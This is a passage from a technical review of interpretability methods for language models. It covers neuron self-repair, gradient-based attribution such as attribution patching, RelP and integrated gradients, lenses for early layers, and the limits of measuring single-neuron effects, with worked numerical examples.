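The method was less convincing on other tasks. Its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. All of these experiments were on attention heads.

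### A test on neurons in newer models

Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from whole layers or heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied it mainly in neurons, using Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models had to judge whether statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted.

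In each model, one or two "core" neurons had a remarkably large effect. Giving them the activations they had on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. The researchers then varied this change gradually, on a scale they call the dose, λ:

core activation = midpoint of the pair + λ × half the difference between the pair

A dose of 1 is the ordinary activation, −1 is the activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron contributed to the correct verdict, by replacing its activation with the value it took on the partner statement. They did the same for some directions written by attention heads and whole MLP layers. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

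contribution = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the later neuron contributes more to the verdict as the core neuron's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the later neuron passes the signal on. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses fairly well. One Gemma neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal.

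Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is part of how the counterweights always respond to the core neurons, not a special response to damage. When the core neurons are ablated, the counterweights' response follows the same linear relationship as before.

The straight line doesn't rule out backups. In our example, let λ be 1 when neuron 1 is present and 0 when it is missing. The eraser then has an own value of 0 and a γ of −2, while the backup has an own value of 1.5 and a γ of −1.5. Both are counterweights, and the backup contributes nothing in the ordinary run only because its two terms cancel. Some of the later neurons in the study had almost no effect in the ordinary run. The result is therefore good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that every component that repairs was erasing beforehand.

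The dose also helps explain why self-repair looks noisy. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −4, far beyond its value on the false statement. If the two activations are 5 and −5, the same ablation is a dose of 0. Ablating a neuron in the same way on every prompt may therefore apply very different doses.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They swapped an activation for its value on a similar statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. Deleting a write often does shorten it, so their result is compatible with the larger estimate for heads.

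γ tended to be larger in size when the core neuron's output vector was better aligned with the later neuron's input weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment predicts only the size of γ, so one still has to run the model to learn whether the later neuron opposes the core neuron or passes on its signal.

The study covers only one task, and the later neurons were chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth. The high proportion of counterweights may not hold for other neurons.

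### Backup mechanism or by-product?

It would be strange for a model to learn a dedicated backup, because nobody ablates its components in normal use. McGrath and colleagues showed that backups can form without dropout, which was an early explanation because it rewards redundancy during training. They conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would have an effect similar to dropout's.

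Much of self-repair follows from what later components already do in ordinary runs, so it doesn't require any component dedicated to repair. Normalisation rescales whatever stream it receives, and an erasing neuron writes less when there is less to erase.

Heads that take over a task are harder to explain this way, but they may not be dedicated backups either. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that many components each act to reduce the remaining error in the model's current prediction. Later heads that can do the same job as an early head would then have little error left to reduce when the early head is present, and more when we remove it.

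Two of their observations support this. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small also copy names in ordinary text, so they don't do it only when other heads are removed. And when the researchers gave these heads the stream that the main name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names in the IOI task too. Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups contributed more as more of the main heads were removed is also consistent with this.

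The idea can't be a general account of how transformers work. Rushing and Nanda report that later layers don't seem to make up for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, and some tasks depend on several components acting in a fixed order. For the name movers, though, a shared task explains the observations at least as well as a purpose-built backup does, without assuming that training prepared the model for ablation.

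## Can gradients estimate the effect of every neuron at once?

To measure every neuron's total effect by ablation, we have to run the model again for each neuron. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives run times for Pythia 1B, a small model with 131,072 neurons. One ablation test over the paper's evaluation sentences takes one to two seconds on a single GPU, so testing every neuron at just one token position would take 36 to 73 hours. A gradient method scored all of them in about 40 seconds. The difference matters even more for larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons.

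A gradient is a list of slopes, each showing how fast the output changes as we slightly raise one internal value. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, works backwards from the output and finds the slopes for every neuron at every position in a single pass. But the slopes describe the effects of very small changes, and ablation is usually a large change.

### Activation times gradient

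Let m be the output we care about, such as A's lead over B, and let x be the residual stream just after a neuron's layer. The gradient of m with respect to x is a vector g, which has one slope for each coordinate of the stream. Raising the neuron's activation a by a tiny amount ε adds εw to the stream, where w is the output vector, and this changes m by ε(g · w). The slope of m with respect to the activation is therefore g · w, and multiplying it by the activation gives

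activation × gradient = a × (g · w) = write · g

So this score is also a projection of the neuron's write, with g as the reference direction. For a last-layer neuron with the final normalisation frozen, g is (u_A − u_B) / scale and the score equals DLA exactly. For an earlier neuron, g also accounts for every path through later heads and neurons, so the score estimates the total effect. Unlike an unembedding direction, g changes with the input and the token position.

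DLA credits a prediction only to neurons at the position where the model makes it. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much DLA leaves out in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each next token in 100 web documents, they found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct token's logit. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time.

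Gradients also account for erasure, at least when the eraser responds to small changes. In the eraser example, raising neuron 1's write slightly makes the later component subtract that much more, so g is zero along the first coordinate and the estimate is 0, the correct total effect. But if the backup stays inactive until most of neuron 1's write is gone, a tiny change doesn't activate it, so the gradient estimate is +2, although the total effect is only +0.5.

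The three-neuron example shows a similar problem in the final normalisation. If we let the scale vary, g is (0.295, −0.327, −0.053). A neuron's true contribution here is the amount by which A's lead falls when we remove it:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DLA | +0.632 | 0 | −0.632 |
| Activation times gradient | +0.590 | −0.264 | −0.622 |
| True contribution | +0.656 | −0.458 | −0.575 |

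The gradient estimate for neuron 2 has the right sign but is little more than half the true size. At the neuron's actual activation of 0.5, the slope of A's lead is −0.53. At 0.25 it is −1.15, and at zero it is 0. Removing the neuron lowers its activation from 0.5 to zero, through the steep part of the curve, which the slope at 0.5 doesn't reflect.

The estimates also don't add up to A's lead. Together with the rest of the model's contribution of +0.295, they sum to zero. This is true of any stream, because normalisation undoes any change in the stream's length, so g is always at right angles to the stream. Splitting up a logit difference therefore requires freezing the scale, which sets neuron 2's score back to zero.

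### Attribution patching

The same slope can estimate the result of activation patching. If a′ is the neuron's activation on the other input, then

estimated change = (a′ − a) × (g · w)

This method, attribution patching, needs one run on each input and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. On the second input from the ablation example, neurons 1 and 3 have activations of 1 and −2 instead of 2 and −1. Attribution patching estimates that copying these values would change A's lead by −0.295 and −0.622, respectively, and the true changes are −0.316 and −0.632. These estimates are better than those for ablation. For neuron 1, this is because copying changes the activation less than ablation does. For neuron 3, both change the activation by the same amount.

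In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each problem was paired with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores and replaced their activations with those from the altered version while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the other task was from the same domain, and by 2.5% when it was from a different one.

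The small drop across domains shows that the chosen neurons weren't simply ones that matter for every task. This is good evidence that attribution patching finds groups of neurons that matter for a particular kind of task. But the test changed hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, so it doesn't measure how accurate the estimate is for any single neuron.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components:

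- **Saturated attention.** A head's attention weights come from a softmax over its attention scores. If one position already has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights, so the slope is close to zero. A large change could still redirect the head completely.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −1.9. Its total effect is +0.1, but overestimating the indirect effect by 10% turns this into −0.09. Small errors in the slopes can therefore hide the neuron or reverse its sign.

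The improved method, AtP\*, calculates the softmax's response to the actual change in attention scores instead of estimating it from the slope. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. Plain attribution patching outperformed the other fast methods tested, and AtP\* did better still. The paper also gives a way to bound the probability that an important component remains undetected, which is useful because a ranking alone doesn't show what was missed.

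Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate. Saturated attention also fits this result, since their models kept the softmax.

### Integrated gradients

A single slope is misleading when the output follows a curve, so one remedy is to average the slope over the whole change. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced this method, integrated gradients, in 2017 to score a network's inputs. For a neuron whose activation goes from a baseline a₀ to its actual value a, the score is

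integrated gradient = (a − a₀) × average slope of m between a₀ and a

For neuron 2 alone, with a baseline of zero, this gives exactly −0.458, because the average slope times the length of the path is the total change, whatever the shape of the curve. Software approximates the average with a limited number of steps, and ten evenly spaced steps give −0.468.

But for one neuron at a time, this is pointless, because a single ablation gives the exact answer with less work. Integrated gradients save time only if we move many neurons together, and then the scores mean something different. If we raise all three neurons from zero to their actual activations in step, we get:

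| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | +0.656 | −0.458 | −0.575 | −0.377 |
| Integrated gradients, all three together | +0.841 | −1.057 | −1.199 | −1.416 |

The second total equals the whole layer's effect on A's lead, which falls from 1.732 to 0.316. The scores divide this joint effect among the neurons, and they don't predict the effect of ablating just one. Neuron 2's share, for example, is more than double the effect of ablating it alone.

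*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for several different calculations inside a model. One version moves the activations directly from the baseline to their actual values. Another moves the model's input embeddings, lets the activations follow, and multiplies the average slope by the activation's total change. This is a good approximation only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate, which isn't the case for a neuron that switches on suddenly. A third version, conductance, avoids this problem by multiplying the slope at each step by the activation's change at that step.

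### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. Rather than averaging many slopes, it changes how the slopes are calculated. The model runs normally, but the backward pass treats parts of it as constants taken from that run. Jafari and colleagues published the method in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time. The rules for Llama 3 are:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
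|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Divide by the scale from the original run, as in frozen DLA |
| Swish, which is x × σ(x) | Keep σ(x) constant, so that Swish becomes a multiple of x |
| Attention | Keep the attention weights constant |
| Gate value times linear input | Halve the gradient that goes to each |

σ(x) is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses similar rules and reports that they turn the model's calculation for a given input almost exactly into a linear one.

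The halving rule prevents double counting. Suppose a gated neuron has a gate input of 3 and a linear input of 2, which gives an activation of about 5.7. The activation is now a constant times the product of the two inputs, so each input times its gradient gives 5.7, for a total of 11.4. Halving the gradients gives each input 2.85, for a total of 5.7. Without this rule, scores would double each time a path passed through a gated MLP layer.

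With all four rules, the scores in a layer account for the whole output, apart from terms such as biases, as they do with integrated gradients. However, a frozen slope can differ from the true slope, even in sign. At a gate input of −2, Swish has a true slope of −0.09, but RelP uses +0.12, the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve. RelP's slope gives the right result for removing the whole gate input but the wrong sign for a small change to it.

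RelP also misses some real effects because it freezes parts of the model. In the last layer, it gives the same scores as frozen DLA, so neuron 2 gets zero and an entropy neuron would get close to zero. Because RelP keeps attention weights fixed, it can't measure how a neuron changes where a head attends. It would therefore miss the main effect of the GPT-2 neuron that switches off a head by making it attend to the first token.

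### How few neurons are enough?

Arora and colleagues tested RelP and integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with *have* rather than *has*. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and kept the ones with the highest scores as the circuit, the part of the model that they took to be responsible for the behavior. They evaluated it on 40 further pairs with two measures:

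- **Faithfulness** is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when all neurons outside the circuit take their average activations. The best score is 1.
- **Completeness** is the share that remains when the neurons in the circuit take their average activations instead. The best score is 0.

With integrated gradients, their circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP output coordinates. They suggest this is because single neurons are more meaningful units than the stream's arbitrary coordinates. Some earlier studies that concluded neurons were a poor basis for circuits had used the MLP output coordinates.

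RelP made the circuits smaller still, with about 200 neurons enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This matches what researchers achieve with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express activations as combinations of more interpretable features. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. RelP's advantage remained when the researchers scored the neurons on single sentences instead of pairs.

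The 200 neurons have to supply only what varies between the sentences in a set, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. The sentences are very similar, so the other neurons' averages still supply everything they have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could produce the right verb with only 200 neurons. In some tests, Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to zero instead, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

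RelP can also score the connections between neurons. If the gradient passes through the MLP layers in between, the score estimates one neuron's total effect on another. If the gradient is blocked at those layers, the score estimates only the direct effect. Direct-effect scores produced better circuits, with over 80% faithfulness from a tenth of the possible connections.

The case for RelP is weaker for larger components. Arora and colleagues ran it on the MIB benchmark, which uses attention heads and whole MLP layers. The table shows how far circuits of various sizes fall short of perfect faithfulness on average, so lower is better:

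| Method | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.08 |

Plain attribution patching has the same average as RelP, which they describe as the best method. So far, RelP is better mainly at scoring neurons, and the evidence for that comes from a narrower set of tasks.

### Checking a ranking with interventions

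Yao and colleagues used RelP only to generate hypotheses, which they then tested by changing activations. They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B with sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", and checked how much the ranking depended on their choice of method:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 of the top 50 neurons |
| RelP from a zero baseline and from the other sentence's activation | All of the top 50, and 944 of the top 1,024 |
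| RelP with and without routes through other MLP layers | 42 of the top 50, but only 356 of the top 1,024 |

The highest-ranked neurons are therefore fairly safe candidates, but the lower ranks depend heavily on whether the score counts indirect routes. A study that reports the top thousand neurons should state which score it used.

The baseline made surprisingly little difference, given that we saw that replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with its value on another input can give opposite signs. This is probably because the most important neurons are nearly inactive for one kind of subject. Ten of them had average activations of about −0.1 for singular nouns and between 1 and 3.6 for plural nouns, so their values on the singular sentence were already close to zero. The baseline would matter for a neuron like neuron 2 in our example, which has the same activation on both inputs.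 Its score is −0.264 with a zero baseline and 0 with the other input's activation as the baseline.

Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head by hand from these rankings and some additional candidates. All 18 neurons were among the top 35 in both RelP and integrated gradients. On new sentences, replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with the circuit's activations on a sentence with the opposite kind of subject moved the preference 83% of the way to the model's preference on that sentence. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%.

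Changing the attention head alone produced most of this effect, scoring 67% and 68%, because the head carries information from the subject to the place where the model predicts the verb. In a test that better isolates the neurons, Yao and colleagues started with the neurons that RelP ranked highest at the subject and added more until the set scored at least 50% on both measures. About 31 neurons were enough in the final model, compared with about 555 early in training, when the model was already just as good at agreement. Ranking the neurons by ablation would have made it very slow to repeat this search throughout the training of 11 models.

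### When several positions carry the same information

Gradients can also be close to zero because the model has spare copies of the information. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that supply the same vector. If we ablate one position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output doesn't change.

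The gradient is zero too. If sⱼ is the attention weight of position j and vⱼ is how much the output would rise per unit of weight on that position, the slope for the position's attention score is

slope = sⱼ × (vⱼ − average of v over all positions, weighted by attention)

When every position with a sizable weight has the same v, the average equals v and the slope vanishes. The gradient then gives almost no credit to a neuron that helps direct the head's attention to one of these positions.

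In the backward pass, GIM (gradient interaction modifications) freezes the normalisation scale and halves gradients at products, much as RelP does. It also recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. If the third position supplies nothing useful, this lowers the average of v, and the slopes for the first two positions at least double. GIM can therefore give credit to neurons that influence where a head attends, which RelP cannot.

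Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. To compare methods, they took the parts of each layer's representation that a method ranked highest, replaced them with their averages, and measured how much the output changed. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked parts. In Llama 3.2 1B, GIM did much better than attribution patching and integrated gradients in early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones. When they scored input words instead, the temperature change helped in most models but sometimes hurt in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and they couldn't establish why. They also acknowledge that the higher temperature affects gradients in other ways, so its benefits may not come from correcting self-repair.

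GIM is more useful for finding components to ablate together than for improving estimates of what ablating one neuron would do. In the example with two identical positions, the ordinary gradient correctly predicts that ablating one position's score has no effect. Edin and colleagues argue that both positions still deserve credit, and compare them to two soldiers in a firing squad whose shots would each have been fatal.

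### Lenses for earlier layers

Gradients can also help interpret early neurons, whose token lists are often unreadable. Several methods put a map between the earlier layer and the unembedding to account for how later layers transform the stream.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the map for each layer. It trains a linear transformation and a constant shift to make the resulting token probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The trained map can use anything in the stream that helps predict the final output, even if the model doesn't use it.

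In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which calculates the map from the model's own gradients. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how each coordinate of the final stream responds to each coordinate of an earlier one. The lens averages this table over 1,000 prompts, over token positions, and over effects on the current and all later positions. The result is one matrix J for each layer, and the lens reads an earlier stream h as

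token probabilities = softmax(unembedding × normalised(J h))

The researchers used the lens to read the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but J is linear, so we can apply it to a single write as well. With the normalisation frozen, the score of a neuron for token t is proportional to a × (uₜ · J w). This formula also shows how the methods are related:

| Method | Map from the neuron's layer to the final stream |
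|---|---|
| Logit lens and DLA | None, so the write counts as it stands |
| Tuned lens | Fitted to predict the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | Average slopes over many texts |
| Activation times gradient | Slopes on one particular text |

Averaging over prompts is meant to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with how the model is using the concept in that prompt. The Jacobian lens therefore shows which words a neuron's write usually makes more likely, now or later in the text, but not what the write does in a given context. If later layers erase the write on half of all texts and double it on the other half, the average slope is 1, so the lens gives the same score as the logit lens, and that score is wrong for every text.

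The lens revealed concepts in middle layers that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. As Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, *halfway* and *done* showed up. But in roughly the first third of the layers, its token lists were still mostly unreadable. The map is linear and has one direction for each token, so it can't properly describe writes whose effects depend strongly on context, or concepts that need more than one token. Early neurons probably produce many of both.

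## Can the effect of a single neuron be measured reliably?

Gradient methods give every neuron its own score. Researchers disagree about whether those scores can be checked by ablating the highest-ranked neurons one at a time. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, argues that the effect of a single neuron is too small to measure. But Arora and colleagues changed a model's answers by adjusting one neuron.

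### One neuron that changes the answer

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer *Austin*, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one they called "say a capital".

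They took the neuron with the highest score in that group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the 50 questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from *Austin* to *Texas*. The model still identifies the state but doesn't go on to its capital, so the neuron seems to matter for the second step.

The other 49 questions test whether the finding from the Dallas question carries over to new inputs, though they all follow the same template. The main gap is that Arora and colleagues don't compare this neuron with random neurons scaled in the same way.

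### Effects below the measurement floor

Mishra studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on school maths problems. Mishra measured how much the model's average loss on its own written reasoning rose when some of its 250,880 neurons were ablated. To find the smallest change this set-up could detect, Mishra made a sham change about the size of a rounding error, which gave a measurement floor of 0.0001. The median effect of ablating one neuron was 0.000024, less than a quarter of the floor.

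Mishra also split the texts in half, calculated the effects separately on each half and compared the rankings. They agreed only when many neurons were ablated together:

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra concludes that researchers should measure groups of at least 100 neurons, or larger components such as attention heads.

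The model ran in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding affects the measurements. Between 16 and 32, for example, the format can store values only in steps of 0.125. A neuron that should move a logit of 20 by 0.01 will usually leave the stored value unchanged and occasionally move it by a full step. Averaging over many tokens recovers some of the lost detail. A more precise format would make smaller effects measurable, but the effects would still be small and could vary from text to text.

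### How far do the two results conflict?

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose ablating a neuron affects only one token in 10,000, where it raises the loss by 1 and so divides the correct token's probability by 2.7. The average loss then rises by 0.0001, which is exactly Mishra's floor. A neuron that is decisive for one kind of answer can therefore be undetectable in an average over all kinds of text.

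The choice of neurons matters just as much. A median describes a typical neuron, but Arora and colleagues tested one that already had a high score. Mishra's other results suggest that high-scoring neurons have larger effects than typical ones. Ablating the top 1% of neurons, about 2,500, raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups of 1% to 10% of the neurons raised it by only 0.007 to 0.085. If the effect were divided equally among the top neurons, each would account for about 0.00028, almost three times the floor. Joint effects may not divide equally, but the scores clearly contain information about which neurons matter.

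Mishra also compared attribution patching with actual ablation for neurons from all parts of the ranking. The rank correlation was 0.65, which Mishra considered too low to trust the scores of individual neurons. But single-neuron ablation must have measured more than noise, since a gradient method couldn't have predicted pure noise this well.

Multiplying an activation by zero is the same as ablating it, so the interventions differ less in size than they might seem to. A change in the top answer doesn't show how large the effect was. If the capital's logit is 0.5 above the state's, a shift of 0.6 toward the state changes the top answer, but if it is 5 above, the same shift does not.

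The two results are therefore compatible. Mishra gives good reason to distrust a ranking of ordinary neurons by their effect on average loss, but this doesn't imply that measuring single neurons is futile by any method. Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on true and false statements also count against that wider claim, since one or two neurons accounted for over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

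### A few units that disable a model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects. They added random noise to a model's input embeddings 100 times and ranked its internal units by how much their activations changed on average. They then set the top-ranked units to zero, adding one at a time, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 units in each of 21 models. In Qwen2.5 72B, zeroing three units raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000.

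As a control, the researchers masked up to 1,000 units in three models with about 70 billion parameters, choosing the units at random, by activation, or by gradient. None of these tests did comparable damage. In three smaller models, the collapse was the same with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, so rounding doesn't explain it.

But most of these units are probably not neurons in the sense used here. The reported fractions imply about 226 million units in Llama 3 8B, which has only 458,752 MLP neurons. Most of the critical units are in the output of the matrix that holds the neurons' output vectors, so each of these seems to be a coordinate of the layer's combined output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes.

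Another of their tests came closer to ablating neurons because it set gate inputs or linear inputs to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, masking the ten top-ranked units of this kind raised the perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, while masking ten random linear inputs hardly changed it. However, an appendix table lists the same figures for the top-ranked units as random masking, so this comparison needs confirming.

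Even the clearest collapse says little about which way a unit pushes. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of seven critical units in Llama 3.3 70B by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.9 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of these units' activations did far less damage than removing the units. It should have done more if the units mattered because they pushed the stream in a useful direction. The size of the activations apparently matters more than their sign, perhaps because they affect normalisation or attention.

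### Why joint effects don't add up

The same study contains a striking case of non-additivity. Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical units in Llama 3.2 1B:

| Units masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1.6 million |

When converted to average loss, the four separate effects add up to 0.09, but the joint effect is 11.4. We should expect this from **redundancy**, where the remaining units can mostly compensate for the removed ones until the last one is gone. Attention heads show a milder version. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 Small's three main name movers and eight backups together, the right name's lead fell by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven separate effects (0.67). For a random set of the same size, the effects were roughly additive.

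Redundant neurons can differ in importance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons involved in using *an* before a vowel. The researchers ablated nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers and measured the KL divergence from the original output. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons kept, 4.56 with none, and 0.68 with only the most important one. Some combinations of the others could also make up for that neuron's absence, so ablating it alone would understate what it can do.

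Joint effects can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If a behavior needs two neurons at once, as in the earlier AND case, the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found a moderate shortfall in groups of twelve neurons that help three small models answer two-step questions. Multiplying the sum of the single-neuron effects by about 0.8 explained 84% to 90% of the variation in joint effect between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the chosen threshold, although rounding could have hidden weaker interactions. For neurons with sizable effects, adding up single effects can be a good approximation.

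Mishra reports a more puzzling mismatch. Ablating a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the summed effects of ablating each neuron separately were negative in all 50, and typically about ten times as large in magnitude as the group's effect. Mishra attributes this to individual effects cancelling out, but a signed sum already includes cancellation, so cancellation alone can't explain the mismatch. If two neurons have independent effects of +3 and −2, both the sum and the joint effect are +1.

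The neurons may interact, but a shared rounding error could produce the same pattern. Suppose rounding makes the intact model's loss 0.00002 too high. Every single-neuron effect is then 0.00002 too low, because each is a difference from that loss. The sum of 100 such effects is 0.002 too low, while the group's effect is only 0.00002 too low, because it uses the intact loss once. Sums that are negative in every group fit this explanation well. Repeating the test with 32-bit numbers would help to distinguish rounding error from interaction.

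### Group ablation and Shapley values

Ablating a group of neurons together avoids adding up tiny measurements and accounts for redundancy within the group. But it doesn't show which members matter or which way each one pushes. A random group of 100 neurons will include some that promote a token and some that suppress it, so the sign of the group's effect may be wrong for many of its members. Grouping neurons that push in a similar direction or serve the same behavior is more informative.

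Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the members of a group. We start with every neuron removed and restore them one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. We then repeat this for every possible order and average the changes for each neuron. For our three-neuron example, with the final normalisation included, the contributions to A's lead are:

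| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one neuron from the full model | +0.656 | −0.458 | −0.575 | −0.377 |
| Shapley value | +0.728 | −0.525 | −1.619 | −1.416 |

The Shapley values and the joint integrated gradients both add up to the layer's whole effect, but they divide it differently. Neuron 3's Shapley value is much larger than the effect of ablating it, because without the other two neurons it would put B well ahead.

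An average can also hide a change of sign in a neuron's effect. Restoring neuron 2 before any other neuron lowers A's lead by 1.392. Restoring it just after neuron 3, when B is ahead, raises A's lead by 1.392. Its Shapley value is negative because neuron 2 narrows A's lead more often than B's, not because it pushes towards B.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to small networks that recognise handwritten digits and to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts" (large blocks of neurons). They ranked the experts by their contributions to arithmetic and tested the ranking on school maths problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one, while removing the top 40 lowered it to zero.

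They didn't apply Shapley values to single neurons in a language model, which would take far more computation. A group of 20 neurons has over a million subsets, so in practice we would have to sample orderings of the neurons. Each step is still a difference between two runs, and rounding error can swamp it, as in ordinary ablation. Shapley values are therefore most practical for a short list of neurons that another method has already found.

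### Is each concept spread over many neurons?

Single neurons could have small effects partly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activations across several neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with the patterns (1,0), (−0.5,0.87) and (−0.5,−0.87). The patterns overlap, which causes little confusion if the concepts rarely occur together. Ablating the first neuron removes the first concept completely and weakens the other two. In a large network, a concept could be spread across so many neurons that ablating any one of them has no noticeable effect on it.

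In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage such spreading by training models in which most weights are zero, with as few as about one in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits in these models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One circuit, for closing quotation marks, used two neurons. The first detected any opening quote, and the second was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

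Gao and colleagues checked the circuits by replacing everything outside them with average activations, which preserved performance on the tasks. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance. The comparison shows that ordinary models spread these tasks over more connections than necessary. This fits superposition, but other effects of ordinary training, such as redundancy, could also produce larger circuits.

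Arora and colleagues question how widely behaviors are spread across neurons, because about 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement. They suggest that gated neurons may let a model represent more concepts while keeping few neurons active. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that getting 80% of addition problems right required keeping far more neurons, 4,587 or about 1% of the total. These counts come from different models and standards of success, so we can't compare them exactly, but clearly no single number of neurons fits every behavior. A behavior may involve hundreds of neurons and still depend heavily on one of them.

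### Checks for a claim about one neuron

Researchers can estimate the noise floor by repeating Mishra's sham change, and they can run the most important comparisons with 32-bit numbers. If a neuron's measured effect is below the floor, the experiment can't show whether the neuron does anything.

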